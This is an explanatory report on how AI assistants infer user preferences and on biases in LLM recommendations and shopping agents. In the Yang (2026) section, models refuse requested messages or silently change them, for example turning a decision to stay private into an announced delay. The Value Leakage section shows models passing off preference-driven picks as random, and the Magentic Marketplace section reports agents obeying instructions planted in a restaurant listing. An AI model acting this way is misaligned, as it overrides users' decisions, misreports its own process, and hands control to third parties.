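### The case for and against each kind

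The best reason to follow a stated preference is that the user can recognise it. If the assistant suggests curry "since you wanted less takeaway", the user knows where the suggestion came from and can say that they have changed their mind. Past orders alone would not have revealed the goal. But people often state goals when nothing is at stake, and the goals go out of date. They can also be vague. A user who used to order takeaway four times a week and now orders only on Fridays is already eating less of it, and the Friday burger may be the exception they meant to keep.

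Past behaviour contains details that nobody would bother to state, such as that the user never orders fish and always eats late. Providing it also takes no effort, and the user paid for those eight burgers with their own money. But an order only shows what someone did in particular circumstances. The fridge may have been empty, a flatmate may have chosen, or the app may have put the burger restaurant at the top of the screen.

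A reflective preference would have the strongest claim of the three if the assistant could know it, since it leaves out the effects of tiredness and missing facts. But nobody can observe it, so the assistant has to work it out from what the user has said and done, and risks filling the gaps with its own view of what a sensible person eats.

### Choosing for next week and choosing for now

People's plans and their choices on the day differ in a fairly predictable way. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to receive in a week's time from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars. A week later the researchers returned and let everyone choose again, pretending not to know what they had picked before. For both choices, they saw some people just after lunch and others late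 in the afternoon, when most would be hungry.

| First choice made | Snack arrived | Chose fruit in advance | Of those, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | 62% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 56% | 69% |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | 44% | 82% |
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 22% | 82% |

About half of the participants had chosen fruit in advance, but fewer than one in five took it in the end. Almost nobody switched to fruit (0 to 8% across the groups).

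Even when the snack would arrive after lunch, people who chose while hungry were less likely to choose fruit. An assistant should therefore be a little cautious about a food goal that the user announced after a large meal. But hunger can't explain all of the switching, because most people who had just eaten on both occasions also gave up their fruit. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure.

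People also choose lowbrow films more often for tonight than for later. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between "highbrow" and "lowbrow" films, either all at once or one at a time. The economist Laibson (2010) gives the figures in a lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. There were 24 films, including highbrow ones such as *Schindler's List* and lowbrow ones such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. When people picked a film for the same night, 66% chose a lowbrow one, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

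Laibson explains the pattern with a simple model of *present bias*, in which people count any benefit that comes later than now at a fraction of its value. Suppose that fraction is a half. The comedy gives 7 units of enjoyment on the night, while *Schindler's List* gives 4 on the night and another 4 afterwards. For tonight, the comedy is worth 7 and *Schindler's List* is worth

4 + ½ × 4 = 6,

so the person picks the comedy. For next week, all the benefits are in the future. The comedy is now worth ½ × 7 = 3.5 and *Schindler's List* is worth ½ × (4 + 4) = 4, so the person picks *Schindler's List*. Their tastes are the same in both cases, and only the time of the decision differs.

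Outside the laboratory the effect looks much smaller. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-mail company, who rented 101,545 films over four months in 2006. Customers could keep three films at home for as long as they liked. Volunteers rated 500 films on how far each was something people feel they *should* watch or *want* to watch, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. Customers kept the "should" films longer, but the estimated difference between *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, and *Alien vs. Predator* was about a day and a half.

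Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that customers rented consecutively. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3% of cases when the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and in 11.3% when it was less of one. Analysed individually, only about 55% of customers showed the expected pattern, so an assistant can infer very little about a particular person from an unwatched documentary on their list.

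Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found a similar result in over a million orders from a North American online grocer (*I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, 2010). When the same customer ordered further ahead, between two and five days before delivery, the share of the bill spent on fresh food rose by 0.24 percentage points for each extra day, or about 37 cents on an average order of $155, and the share spent on treats fell by 0.04 points. Next-day orders, however, were about as healthy as orders placed two days ahead, perhaps because people had particular meals in mind. The researchers also couldn't rule out that people order early in weeks when they eat better anyway.

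The laboratory and field figures measure different things, so the gap between them may exaggerate how much the effect shrinks. A DVD customer could watch the comedy tonight and the documentary tomorrow, but an Amsterdam office worker got only one snack. The Friday user, who gets only one dinner, is like the office worker in this respect.

These studies show that people want different things at different times, but can't settle which choice the assistant should respect. The results don't show whether the office workers were glad of their Mars bars an hour later. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want, but don't answer.

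Read and van Leeuwen offer one reason to remind people of their plans. They noticed that people who had planned to eat fruit seemed more likely to eat it, and they advise planning to eat a salad at McDonald's even though you will probably order the hamburger. The evidence is thin. Of the two groups who were hungry when the snack arrived, the one that had planned on more fruit had only about two more fruit-eaters out of fifty.

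### More consumption, less benefit

An assistant that infers preferences from behaviour can leave users worse off even if its developer has no interest in exploiting them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

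Their model concerns online platforms and splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it, while the deliberate self thinks ahead and cares about the whole session. For someone watching short videos, it works like this:

1. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, by comparing what it expects from the session with the value of doing something else. That alternative is worth *W* for each video's worth of time.
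2. Each video is worth *v* on average to the deliberate self while it still wants to watch. After each one, there is a probability *q* that it wants more. Otherwise it has had enough, and any further videos are worth nothing to it.
3. Each video also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next video. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides, and leaves if it has had enough.

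The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. The user's net benefit from the session is the value of the videos they wanted minus the value of the time they spent on all of them:

*v*/(1 − *q*) − *W* × [1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)].

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75. The user then wants four videos on average and gets a value of 8 from them. The table shows what happens as the videos become harder to resist.

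| Probability *p* that a video appeals to the impulsive self | Average videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 13, if the user opens the app | −5, so they don't open it |

The user watches more and more videos but benefits less and less from them, and then quits. A platform that measured success by videos watched would see steady improvement until that point. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

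Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* is 0 and better videos raise *q* to 0.875, the user watches eight videos on average and has a net benefit of 8. In the table, a user who watched eight videos had a net benefit of 0. The platform can't tell these two users apart by counting videos, even if its only goal is to make them happy.

The model applies more directly to an assistant that recommends another episode than to one that chooses dinner, because people don't keep eating all evening just because more food arrives. But the problem of inference is the same in both cases. We would expect eight burger orders both from someone who loves burgers and from someone who is tired on Fridays and taps the first thing they see.

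The host in the example can still trust some of what his guests do. If they empty the salad bowl, he can safely refill it. Similarly, an assistant can rely on a user's past behaviour when they have shown no sign of feeling conflicted about it, such as always leaving out the coriander or watching foreign films with subtitles. It should rely on behaviour less when the user has said they want to change it.

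In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual preferences and give the impulsive self's pleasure no value. They adopt this disputable assumption as a point of view and don't argue for it at length. Someone who thinks an idle hour of silly videos has some value would estimate smaller losses than those in the table.

What people respond to on social media can differ from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that put the newest tweets first. The engagement-based ranking showed people more tweets that were emotionally charged and hostile to their political opponents. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about those opponents, and they did not prefer the political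 tweets the algorithm selected.

Milli and colleagues then explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced the angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Similarly, an assistant that relied on stated preferences to choose films might never suggest anything outside the genres a user once listed. The findings may not apply as well to choices such as what to have for dinner, because political tweets can hold people's attention by making them angry and food rarely does.

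### Whose reflection is it?

An assistant that claims to serve people's reflective preferences is hard to argue with. If a user asks for a burger, it can reply that on reflection they would want a salad, and nobody can check whether that is true. The assistant may be presenting its own preference as the user's, which is a particularly irritating form of paternalism.

It's also not obvious that reflection favours salad. Keinan and Kivetz argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people can be too farsighted, and that their regret at choosing virtue over pleasure grows with time. Someone who chose work over a holiday, for example, may regret it more years later than they did the following week. Anyone is unlikely to regret a single Friday salad for years, but these findings undermine the assumption that a more distant and thoughtful view always supports the virtuous option.

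Many people would probably choose something in between. Liu and colleagues (2015) found that when bundles mixed healthy and unhealthy food, people tended to prefer those that were between a quarter and a half unhealthy. People rated bundles with a small unhealthy part as healthier than the others but about as tasty. For the Friday user, that might mean a home-cooked dinner with some oven chips.

The best reply to the objection is that the assistant can mention the conflict and let the user settle it, so it doesn't have to work out what they would want on reflection. For example, it could say, "I'd go for lentil curry, since you wanted less takeaway, but if you'd rather have a burger tonight, just say." The assistant has still made a pick, so the user doesn't have to make the choice they wanted to avoid. If they answer "burger", the assistant should help them get one without commenting on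 the choice.

The assistant influences the user's answer by choosing when to raise the conflict. On a Friday evening, the user is hungry and the burger is half an hour away. They would be more likely to choose the curry if asked after lunch on a Sunday, assuming they are like the office workers in Amsterdam. A useful weekly reminder can easily become nagging, so if the user turns down the curry several Fridays in a row, the assistant should stop mentioning the goal every week and ask once, at a calmer moment, whether they still have it.

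An assistant should appeal to what the user would want on reflection only if it can point to something they said. The Friday user mentioned takeaway, so the assistant can bring that up. If they had never said anything about their eating habits, "you'd feel better after a salad" would just be the assistant's opinion. Developers can also check whether the reflective preferences a model attributes to users ever include a burger or an action film. If they never do, they are probably the model's own preferences.

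### When an old preference overrides a new instruction

When a user says "Just pick dinner for me", the assistant may use what it knows about their goals to choose. A user who says "Order me a burger" has already chosen, and if the assistant refuses the order because of those goals, it is using the user's past against them.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant builds up a picture of the user over many exchanges, then lets that picture override what they ask for now. In one of the public complaints Yang collected, a user asked an assistant for one last image prompt. The assistant refused, listed the pictures the user had already asked for that day, noted that they had announced several "final" attempts, and accused them of procrastinating.

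Yang then ran a controlled test of six models, with 45 runs each. In each run, the model spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's past decision to remove a senior employee called Alex with that executive. In some runs the executive remained sure of the decision, in others they wavered, and in others they came to regret it. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as an email offering Alex the job back.

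| Model | Wrote the requested message | Wrote it, but with changes nobody had asked for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 |

Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test wrote the message every time, so the request alone didn't make them refuse. When Kimi didn't write the message, it usually refused outright. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything.

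In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies contained that email. 45 withheld it, and 36 contained an email that instead announced a pause or delay to the stock market listing. An open refusal is annoying, but the user at least knows about it, whereas they may not notice that the assistant has changed their decision in the email.

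Yang's experiment suggests that many people wouldn't notice, or wouldn't object, if an assistant changed what they had asked for. Participants managed an imaginary investment, decided to withdraw it and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the scripted assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three quarters of the 60 sent it, including 11 who still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

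These were important decisions about jobs and money, and a good human adviser might also ask an executive who suddenly reversed course what had changed. That would be an odd question to ask about a burger. The models may well push back less about dinner, since there is much less to argue about. But an assistant could still quietly make a substitution, such as ordering the small burger, or the plant-based one, for a user who asked for neither. If the assistant thinks the user might prefer one of these, it should say so before ordering.

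Users can also authorise the assistant to hold them to a rule. One programmer in Yang's collection told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn. When they later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and they were delighted. Similarly, if a user has said "Don't let me order takeaway on Fridays", the assistant could reasonably push back at least once when they try to. A user who has said only "I want to eat less takeaway" has stated a goal without giving the assistant that permission.

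### How well models remember and apply preferences

An assistant's information about a user usually comes from the current conversation or from a memory system, which saves facts or summaries from earlier chats. When a new request arrives, the system looks for saved notes that seem relevant and adds them to the text the model reads before it replies. The system may save the wrong information or fail to find a relevant note, and the model may ignore a correct note or give it too much weight.

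*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a test of whether models follow preferences that users stated or implied earlier in long conversations. The user later asks a question whose ordinary answer would go against the preference. For example, a user says they don't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a typical list of attractions would be full of jazz. To pass, the model has to make the connection without a reminder. Dinner requests often work the same way, because "just pick dinner for me" contains no hint that the user once mentioned takeaway.

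More recent models can recall a user's position over a conversation of moderate length. When Yang's simulated executive asked the six models for their opinion after the request, 268 of 270 replies took a position based on the earlier discussion. GPT-5.5 did so every time, although it had written every message without resisting. So a model can remember what a user used to think and still do what they ask now. However, recalling a position after ten rounds on one subject is easier than recalling a single mention of takeaway from months of chats.

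Models with memory also apply old preferences where they don't belong. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for three forms of this *over-personalisation*: bringing up irrelevant memories, repeating the same ones, and agreeing too readily with the user because of them. Adding a memory system lowered the models' scores by between 26% and 61%, meaning that they over-personalised more.

With GPT-4o-mini, the overall score fell from 83 to 56 when the memory system retrieved stored passages that resembled the question, and to 40 with MemU, a more elaborate system. On questions where the memories were completely irrelevant, the score fell from almost 100 to 78 with simple retrieval and to 38 with MemU. Systems that summarised memories or built a profile of the user generally did worse than simple retrieval.

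The comparison makes memory look worse than it is overall, because a model without memory can't apply an old preference and so was bound to do well on those questions. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant notes. The result for the more elaborate systems is still worrying, because a developer would naturally want a profile of the user for recommending dinners and films.

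### One vegan dinner

Suppose the Friday user once asked for a vegan recipe because a friend was coming to dinner, but didn't mention the friend. The memory system saved the note "User is vegan", and a month later the assistant answers "just pick dinner for me" with a tofu stir-fry.

The assistant had only weak evidence for this. Imagine 100 users, five of whom are vegan, and suppose that all five ask for a vegan recipe in a given month. If five of the other 95 also ask for one, because they have a guest or are curious, only half of the ten people who asked are vegan. In its note, the assistant recorded an even chance as a fact. It also ignored the user's burger orders, which would have made it much less likely that the user was vegan if the burgers were beef.

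The mistake can also reinforce itself. A tired user may eat the stir-fry because it's good enough and they don't want to discuss it. If the assistant infers from this that they like vegan food, it will suggest more, and after a few Fridays the history will contain several vegan dinners the user never asked for. An assistant should therefore give less weight to a suggestion the user merely accepted than to a dish they asked for by name.

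A better note would be "Asked for a vegan dinner recipe on 6 November, reason unknown". It records the request and leaves the interpretation until the assistant needs it. By December, the note would carry little weight if the user had regularly chosen burgers since. If the assistant uses the note, it can say so, which lets the user easily correct any mistake: "I suggest a tofu stir-fry because you asked for something vegan last month. Do you eat meat?"

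The assistant should remember a peanut allergy until the user says otherwise, even if they mentioned it only once, a year ago. If the user doesn't have the allergy after all, the only harm is a dinner without peanuts.

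## What distorts the choices that language models make for people?

When the Friday user asks for dinner, the assistant can use a stated goal and weeks of orders. A new user who types "pick me some headphones" gives it almost no information. The model still has to name a pair, so it relies on patterns it learned in training, such as which brands reviewers mention most, and on whatever stands out in the list it is given. This often works, because what suits most people will often suit a stranger. The choice is distorted when it depends on something the user has no reason to care about, such as a product's place on the page. Researchers can detect this by changing only that factor and running the choice again.

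### The order of the options

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and an AI shopping agent had to buy one for someone with no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned badges such as "Sponsored" at random. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

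They then fitted a standard choice model, in which each product *j* has a score *U<sub>j</sub>* and the agent buys it with probability

exp(*U<sub>j</sub>*) / [exp(*U*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*U*<sub>8</sub>)].

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.22 to a product's score, and being in the second column rather than the last added another 0.56. The estimates imply that, among eight otherwise identical products, the one in the second column of the top row would get about 27% of purchases and the one in the bottom right corner would get 4.5%. If position had no effect, each would get 12.5%.

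All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column, Claude towards the middle two and Gemini towards the two on the right. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when the agent received a plain text list instead of a page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose customers even if nothing in the shop had changed.

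*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, reports a different order effect in a simulated market where assistants bought Mexican food or hired contractors by talking to agents that represented the businesses. When three businesses were identical, the order of search results hardly affected the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the order in which offers arrived had a large effect. Models accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and the third almost never. Taking the first decent dinner saves a tired person effort, but an agent could usually wait for two more offers with little extra effort.

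Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the evidence on the newer ones is mixed. According to *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the position of options moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. But the questions in that test had right answers, and position probably matters most when the options are close. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which agents choosing between equivalent software tools still favoured some because of their position or provider.

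The easiest remedy is to shuffle the options before the model sees them. This takes almost no computing time and stops the same seller from benefiting every time, but each user's pick still depends partly on the random order. Shuffling also discards useful information if the list ran from the nearest restaurant to the farthest.

The assistant can instead choose twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose a model picks whichever of two equally good pairs of headphones comes first 80% of the time. Its two answers will then disagree with probability

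0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the two comparisons disagree, the assistant should treat the pair as a tie or look for another fact that separates them. Comparing twice doubles the computing and may double the wait, which is reasonable for expensive headphones but excessive for dinner. When offers arrive one at a time, the assistant can wait for a fixed number or a fixed period before comparing them, though this adds a short delay.

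### Familiar names

Language models learn many associations with well-known brands in training and none with unknown ones. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, review counts and descriptions. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

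This preference was easy to overturn. The researchers estimated that the models would choose an invented brand half the time if its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. With the smallest rating advantage in the test, Claude Sonnet chose the invented brand only 22% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. The brand name therefore worked mainly as a tiebreaker. A cautious shopper might use the same tiebreaker, but it puts a new company with an equally good product at a serious disadvantage.

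More recent models also favour big brands. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity 80 questions about insurance, travel, fashion and sport in the Italian market. They measured each brand's popularity by how often people searched for its name on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared in the answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

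Web search barely changed how much the models favored popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it. One possible reason is that a model selects some brands before it receives any search results. Among the travel brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned, 45% of the most popular were in its first search query, compared with 7% of the least popular.

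Popular brands may be better, so these counts don't prove that the models are biased. Monaco and colleagues therefore took real product pages and changed only the names on them. Four models ranked each page among five, where 1 is best. The pages' average rank was 3.21 under their real brands and 3.65 under invented ones. When the researchers substituted other real brands, the more popular ones did no better than the less popular ones. Whether a model recognises a name seems to matter more than how famous the name is.

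When assistants recommend restaurants, how much people have written about a place seems to matter more than how much they liked it. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, listed 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars around Canggu and Ubud in Bali, then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity for recommendations in 96 ways. Venues with many reviews or their own website were more likely to appear. A higher star rating didn't make a venue more likely to appear, but it did help the venues that appeared to be listed first. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the subject. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) similarly reports that restaurant picks followed visibility three to five times as strongly as quality, and that the gap was widest when the model answered from memory.

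Telling the model who is buying helps a little. When Monaco and colleagues added three sentences about the buyer's stage of life, experience and attitude to price, the link between popularity and mentions weakened by about 10 to 20%. Getting this information takes a clarifying question, unless the assistant already has it. An assistant can also hide brand names while it compares specifications. This removes useful information about reliability along with the bias, and it doesn't always work, since models could still guess the brand from 38% of the anonymised pages.

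### Wording written to attract the model

Sellers have a reason to adjust their listings if a small difference can decide a sale. Allouah and colleagues used the mock shop to estimate how a single change to a product's listing would affect how often an agent bought it, starting from a rate of 10%.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
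| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents slightly marked down labeled advertisements, but this doesn't show how an assistant would treat a seller who pays its developer. They trusted the shop's endorsement much more, even though the researchers had assigned it at random.

Allouah and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one product's description, without inventing any features, so that the shopping agent would be more likely to choose it. Three quarters of these rewrites had no significant effect. Some of the others produced large gains, including one of 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the shopping agent.

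False claims can be even more effective. In Chu and Hou's tests, an invented brand with the same specifications as the real one won about 4% of the time with a neutral description and 73% with made-up clinical evidence. Warnings about limited stock raised the 4% only to about 12%. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand used the fake evidence, but recovered to 94% when all nine did. Each seller has a reason to make such claims, but sellers gain almost nothing once they all do.

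Bansal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted fake awards and invented popularity, while GPT-4o and smaller open models often paid the businesses that used them. Some of these models also followed instructions to the agent planted in a restaurant's description, and sent all their payments to that restaurant. A model that resists one trick may not resist others. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, lines such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced the accuracy of all the models, including Gemini 3 Pro, by 18.5 to 24.5 points.

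Changing only the style of a product page seems to have little effect on how newer models rank it. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite product pages in three ways that kept every fact, and the pages rose by only 0.02 places on average. The gains in the mock shop may have been larger because the models were older, or because its agents saw only short listings, where a single phrase matters more.

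An assistant can protect the user by copying the same few facts from every listing into a table, such as price, weight, battery life and return period, and choosing from the table. This adds a step and loses anything that doesn't fit a column. It also doesn't catch false claims, since an invented trial would be entered as "clinically tested: yes". The assistant has to check any claim that decides the choice against a source other than the seller, which takes longer. The user can help by saying what matters to them. When Allouah and colleagues told their agents to prioritise price, the "Overall Pick" badge had much less influence on the agents' choices.

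### The same suggestion for everyone

A good recommendation for one person can cause problems if thousands of people receive it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

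Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will resemble each other simply because they share a subject. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. But pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so a shared subject doesn't explain all of the similarity. When the critics asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may make that comparison just as often.

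Pitenin's counts allow an estimate of how such sameness could affect a town's restaurants. Suppose 10,000 people around Canggu and Ubud ask an assistant where to eat, and each goes to one of the places it recommends. If each venue's share of diners matches its share of the study's recommendations, the result is as follows.

| Venues | Diners in total | Diners per venue |
|---|---|---|
| The most recommended venue | 190 | 190 |
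| The next 4 | 580 | 145 |
| The next 20 | 2,080 | 104 |
| The other 664 recommended venues | 7,150 | about 11 |
| The 4,087 venues never recommended | 0 | 0 |

An even spread would give each venue about two diners, though people don't spread themselves evenly without an assistant either. If the 10,000 requests come over a month, the most recommended venue gets about six extra diners a night, which it could easily manage. The effect is more serious for the 86% of venues that get no diners from these requests. They aren't all obscure, since 73% of venues with at least 50 ratings were never recommended.

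Pitenin's questions came from eight kinds of customer, including families and remote workers, and the answers usually named several places. An assistant that gave everyone a single pick could concentrate business much more. If half of the 10,000 received the same name, that restaurant would get about 167 extra diners a night, enough to fill 60 seats almost three times. The people in the queue would be worse off because of the crowd, even if the restaurant would have suited each of them on a quiet night.

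Current assistants vary more than this. When Pitenin repeated a question to the same system, between 22% and 45% of the venues named in either answer appeared in both. Different assistants also favoured different venues, so people who use different ones won't all end up in the same place.

Omissions that models share are harder to avoid. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, gave five models lists of 100 real restaurants near neighbourhoods in five American cities. For each list, the models chose ten restaurants for each of 320 invented customers. On average, a model never chose 41.5% of the restaurants. All five models left out the same 18.8% of the restaurants, about nine times the share expected if their omissions were unrelated.

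The models in that study included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so newer models have the problem too, though they mention a slightly wider range of places. When the researchers gave the models no list, GPT-4o-mini never mentioned 97.7% of local restaurants, compared with 91.1% for GPT-6 Luna.

Chen and colleagues also compared the recommendations with where people actually eat. They estimated that if 10% of meals followed the models' advice, the average McDonald's would lose about $42,000 a year and the average independent restaurant would gain about $14,000. Popularity bias therefore doesn't always favour the biggest chains. Some people will welcome this shift, but it is unlikely to help those who want a cheap burger.

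To get more variety, an assistant can ask the model for several suitable options and have ordinary software pick one at random. Suppose five dinners are worth 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 and 9.2 to the Friday user. Random picks average 9.6, which is 0.4 less than always serving the best. By the sixth Friday of lentil curry, the user would probably accept that loss gladly. The software can also skip recent picks if there is a record of them.

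Changing how the model samples its words is less effective. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed to increase variety, and 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by changing the prompt, which takes little effort. For headphones, more variety is usually not worthwhile, because some buyers would get worse headphones just to spread sales more evenly.

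### Random picks that aren't random

The draw has to take place outside the model because models are poor at choosing at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model to make each kind of random choice 200 times. It picked 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the researchers ruled out 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also picked some numbers disproportionately often.

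Much of this seems to come from training models to follow instructions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models with this training almost never choose the first or last number in a range and tend to avoid round numbers. Models without it choose more evenly. A likely explanation is that the training examples contain people's own habits when they try to sound random. The bias can also depend on the language of the request. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly between −10 and 10 in English but showed no variety in Chinese.

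A biased coin does no harm to a user who likes ramen and curry equally, but it matters when two people disagree. Suppose a couple ask an assistant to flip a coin every Friday to decide who picks the film, and he always calls heads. If heads comes up 85% of the time, he will pick about 44 films a year and she will pick about eight.

A model can also favour the option it rates more highly. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate chats, they asked the models to pick one of two activities completely at random for friends who couldn't agree on their weekend plans. GPT-5.5's picks correlated strongly with its own scores (0.82). Models tended to give low scores to riskier, more expensive or more controversial activities. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave 73 to climbing a mountain and 20.5 to an expensive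 night at a club.

The scores may partly reflect the model's judgment of what was good for the friends, but the friends had asked it to leave preferences out. The models also usually presented their picks as random, so the friends had no reason to suspect that the rejected activity had not had an equal chance.

The correlation fell only to 0.53 when GPT-5.5 had access to a clock, whose last digits can serve as random numbers. The model often checked the time before deciding which digits would stand for which activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14, probably because people nearly always match heads to the first option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, even without a tool, but were biased at lower settings. Reasoning at that level takes more time and computing than a coin flip.

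A fairer method is to give both options to a small program that picks one at random and returns its name, so the model has no result to interpret. The developer has to provide the program, and each draw adds a short delay. The assistant should run it once and report whatever comes back. An assistant without such a tool can set the rule and let the user flip a coin: "Heads for ramen, tails for curry. Have you got a coin?"

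## What changes when the assistant can also spend the user's money?

An assistant that recommends the wrong headphones in a chat wastes a few seconds of the user's time. An *agent*, an assistant that can act as well as reply, may already have bought them, leaving the user to return them. The agent also has to work out whether the user wanted it to buy anything. "Just pick dinner for me" asks for a suggestion, so an assistant with a saved card and access to a delivery app should still ask before ordering. "Get me some decent headphones" is less clear, because "get" can mean "find" or "buy".

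### One purchase, from request to return

| Step | What the user has authorised | What the assistant should check |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | A search, and perhaps a purchase | Whether to buy, the budget, and what the headphones are for |
| Searching | A look at shops' public pages | Which shops it couldn't search |
| Choosing | A recommendation | Whether the pair meets each requirement |
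| Confirming | No payment yet | Whether the user has seen the model, seller, total price and return terms |
| Paying | This order at this price | Whether the basket and total still match what the user approved |
| Returning | Nothing until the user asks | The deadline, who pays the postage, and whether the refund arrives |

Agents still often fail at the first step. The payments company Visa (2026) tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks. In one task, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but leaves out their budget and their need for gaming features. To pass, a model had to find out everything the customer needed and then choose a suitable product, or buy nothing if nothing was suitable. The models passed 57.2% of attempts, and the best ones passed 82.2%.

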